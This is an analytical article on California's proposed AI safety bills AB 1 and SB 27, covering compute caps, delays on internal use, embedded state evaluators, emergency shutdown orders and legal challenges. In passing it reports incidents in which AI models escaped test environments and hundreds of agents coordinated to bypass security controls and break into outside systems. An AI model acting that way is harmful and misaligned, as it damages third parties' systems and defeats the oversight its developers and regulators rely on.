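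The main concern is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If automated research cut the time a developer needs to produce a new model from six months to three weeks, testers who need a month to examine a model would not finish before it had built its successor. A reviewer's power to override individual answers would not prevent this.

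### The state's November report

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules two years after he vetoed SB 1047. The order revived the "kill switch" from the vetoed bill, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November with advice from four outside experts. A press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarizes its recommendations:

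- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap the development and use of RSI.

The first recommendation clearly departs from SB 53, under which each developer writes its own standards. The press release justifies the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms.

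The report is not binding, and Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom also asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a minimum that states could exceed.

### What AB 1 would require

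AB 1 would amend SB 53. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cites an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on her web page *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). In the attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to get around security controls and break into outside systems. It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this to the state, so the public has depended on what companies choose to disclose.

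The new bill would cover more developers because, Mowshowitz writes, it lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the current figure. The heaviest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever their revenue. A well-funded startup with little revenue, which is exempt from most of SB 53's duties, would therefore have the same duties as an established company.

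Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risks, including RSI, before using it internally and again before release. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, or within one hour, instead of 24, if lives were in imminent danger.

The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers. These evaluators would have less reason to please the company than Illinois's annual auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. But people who work inside a company for years can come to see problems the way its staff do. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long it stations an inspector at any one nuclear power plant.

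AB 1 would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for such an order.

In the earlier example, a developer finds two weeks before launch that its filter misses 5% of dangerous requests about viruses. Under SB 53, state officials might learn of this on the day of release. Under AB 1, an evaluator inside the company could learn of it in time to warn the state, which could suspend the launch if it judged the danger serious enough. The outcome would depend on how the final bill defines an emergency and whether officials would act on incomplete evidence.

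An emergency order can work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June showed. Such an order would do little about downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### How SB 27 would slow AI research

SB 27 is the more ambitious bill. State Senator Josh Becker, who introduced it, calls it "AI pacing legislation" in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. Five labs currently meet both thresholds, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

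The most detailed account of how the bill works comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they also list many weaknesses. Two limits would start on 1 April 2027:

1. **A cap on research computing.** A company could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development, which includes training models, running experiments and running AI agents.
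2. **A delay on internal use.** For a certain period after a model's weights last changed, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate its own frontier research.

The bill leaves both numbers blank, so nobody can yet say how strict it would be. From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of development or require companies to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

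| | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on frontier research that triggers the main duties | More than $100 million a year | More than $1 billion a year |
| What the company must do | Assess and address severe risks before internal use and release | Stay under the research cap and wait before using new models in research |
| What it must report | Critical incidents, within 24 hours or one hour | Computing use and model capabilities, every month |
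| Who checks | State-assigned evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers, from October 2028 |
| What the state could order | Suspension of training, use or release | Limits on research computing and internal use, and a minimum share for safety |

Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for research, its total computing power doubles every year, and the state caps the research share at 40%. The company immediately loses a third of its research computing, but after about seven months of growth it is back to the amount it had before the cap. Its research computing still doubles every year, staying about seven months behind where it would have been without the cap. To slow that growth, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage.

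The delay on internal use works differently because it applies again to every new model. If the delay were 90 days, a company that finished a model on 1 March could sell it that day but could not use it to automate research until 30 May. This would matter most once AI systems did most of the research, since the company would have to wait before using each generation to help build the next.

### Ways around SB 27

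Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a new model just below the line may be better than a larger one from several months earlier. A company could then use the small model for research without waiting for the large one. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two main problems and want legislators to remove or revise the exemption. Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047.

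Companies could also move the research elsewhere. A startup could buy access to a new model on its first day and use it for AI research without delay, and the results might reach the developer. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing operations, so a company with several kinds of chips could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

State officials would have trouble detecting any of this at first. The monthly reports would include how each company divides its computing power and how much its employees say AI speeds up their work. But independent verification would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the bill does not give the regulator power to conduct its own audits before then. If AB 1 also passed, its evaluators might be able to check the figures sooner, depending on what information they could access under the final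 text.

The maximum fine would be $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. At $1 million a day, a company that exceeded its cap for 90 days would owe $90 million, less than a tenth of any covered company's annual research spending. The percentage legislators choose will therefore largely determine whether a rich company has a financial reason to comply.

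### Arguments for and against the bills

Supporters say companies cannot slow down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at Becker's press conference, said developers skip basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A limit on all developers would reduce that risk. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, which would leave legislators little time.

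Mowshowitz lists OpenAI employees who support both bills and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will support them. Their views are not company policy, but they make it harder to dismiss the bills as the work of people who do not understand the technology. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed neither bill but wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own."

An obvious objection is that California's limits would help competitors it cannot reach, such as Chinese developers. Becker replied that the United States will not win the race by creating a system that people "can neither understand nor control." That is a good reason for limits, but it does not solve the problem of a competitor that has none. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would gain "quite optimistically, a year or so," and that governments would use the time to negotiate broader limits. If those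 negotiations failed, the slowdown would have achieved less, and companies outside California's reach would have caught up.

A slowdown also delays the benefits of better models, such as progress in medicine. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how likely recursive self-improvement is in the near future and how much safer a few more months would make it. Experts disagree about both. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 now but writes that a year ago he would have feared that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

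SB 27's limits apply only to the largest developers, so the common objection that strict AI rules protect large companies from smaller rivals is weak against it. The objection has a little more force against AB 1, whose $100 million threshold covers some companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders.

Opponents could also argue that California already has enough law. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sponsors both bills, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. Existing law may therefore apply to such incidents, but only after they happen.

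Some legislators want to go further. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a Senate package that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. Another bill would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

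### Staff, expertise and secrecy

The Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under the two bills, it would also have to judge whether a model was too dangerous to keep running and decide every quarter how much research five of the world's most advanced AI labs could do. Being too strict or too lenient could do serious harm.

Money should not be the main obstacle. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, putting 20 in each of the five labs would cost $40 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $5 billion or more that the labs together spend on frontier research. The state could charge the developers for this, as New York will for its new office.

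Finding the people will be harder. Business groups have complained that California has almost no qualified AI auditors, and the labs can pay far more than a state agency. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on verification organizations and AI auditors. But few people outside the labs have evaluated whether a model might design its successor, which takes different skills from checking a hiring tool for bias.

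Oversight could also expose company secrets. Evaluators would see unreleased models and research plans, which competitors and foreign governments would want to steal. The monthly reports could reveal a company's strategy, for example if it suddenly moved a large share of its computing power from customers to research. Legislators could keep some details confidential, but then outsiders could not check whether the state was enforcing the cap.

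State evaluators without security clearances also could not see the results of the National Security Agency's classified tests, so they might approve a model that federal testers considered dangerous.

### Companies and computers in other states

California has an unusual advantage in regulating AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. But a developer can train a model in another state's data center or move its headquarters. If it left, it would still have to follow California's rules on products sold in the state unless it stopped selling to a market of nearly 40 million people. Rules on internal research are easier to avoid, since a company could do the research elsewhere and sell only the finished product there.

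The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have derived from this a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. A court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

The most useful precedent for California is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is generally invalid if it in practice controls business elsewhere.

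The same reasoning should support AB 1's rules on release. California would be setting conditions on a product sold to Californians, and preventing mass casualties is at least as strong a local interest as the treatment of pigs. Neither bill seems to favor California companies, which might even be hurt most because they have the most staff and research in the state.

SB 27's cap is harder to defend when it applies to a company based in Texas that does its research in Tennessee. In the pork case, the Supreme Court distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. Research in Tennessee involves no sale in California, although a model that escaped from a Tennessee lab could attack computers in Los Angeles within minutes. Legislators could make the bill easier to defend by applying the cap only to companies that sell their models in California.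 A company could then avoid the cap by leaving the California market, just as a farmer can avoid the pork law.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let states require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients. They are more skeptical when a state makes a company give opinions on a controversial subject.

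In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that parts of two California laws probably violated the First Amendment. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The state argued that the reports on children would stay confidential, but the court still found that requirement probably unconstitutional.

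SB 27's figures on computing power look more like a list of ingredients. AB 1's risk assessments are easier to challenge, because a developer must give its opinion on how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. California could answer that the 2024 cases were about which speech websites should allow, while AB 1 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The difference is real, and courts have long accepted safety testing of dangerous products, but the Ninth Circuit has not had to decide whether this applies to AI models.

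Embedded evaluators could reduce the problem by examining the model and writing the assessment themselves, because the state would then be inspecting a company rather than making it express an opinion. A developer might still argue that a model or its output is speech, and that an order suspending the model's release is censorship. California would have a better answer if the order was short and rested on specific evidence, and if a court could review it quickly.

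### The federal order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also directed officials to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or on states' own purchase and use of AI.

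An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute, using much the same arguments as a company would. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so there is currently little federal law for AB 1 or SB 27 to conflict with.

The threat of a lawsuit can still influence legislators, and a lawsuit can stop a law without a final ruling. Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's first AI act 17 days after a court temporarily blocked enforcement of the original. A temporary block would be especially damaging to SB 27 because its supporters want to slow research in 2027. A year-long block could defeat almost all of that purpose, even if the court then upheld the bill.

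### The draft Great American AI Act

Congress poses a greater threat to both bills, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Newsweek reports that members of both parties have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework. For three years after enactment, the act would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and its text could change.

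The cap and the delay in SB 27 regulate development, so the draft would probably displace both. Parts of AB 1 are also vulnerable, especially the power to suspend training and the assessment before internal use. The outcome is less clear for a requirement to assess a finished model before selling it, because a court would have to decide whether that regulates the model's development or its sale. Rules on how a business uses AI, such as Colorado's right to human review or the laws on insurance denials, would be much less likely to be displaced because they do not regulate how anyone builds a model.

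If Congress passed the draft on 1 July 2027, SB 27's cap could have been in force for only three months. The draft's three-year ban on such laws would last until July 2030, well past the date in 2028 when the companies' reports would first have been verified.

Whether this would leave the public less safe depends on what the federal framework required. A national law could cover companies in every state and would avoid most of the Commerce Clause problem. If that law relied on voluntary testing, as the federal program does now, it would remove California's rules without replacing them.

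### The timetable for 2027

AB 1 has powerful backing in Sacramento, since Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas co-authored it and the attorney general is a sponsor. It would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). SB 27 is based on a much less familiar idea, and legislators still have to fill in its most important numbers.

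The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and California's legislature begins its main work the next day. California committees normally cannot hear a bill until 30 days after its introduction, so the first hearings could be in January. Laws passed in a regular session usually take effect the following January. For SB 27's limits to start on 1 April, legislators would have to pass the bill as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Becerra would have to sign it within three months of taking office.
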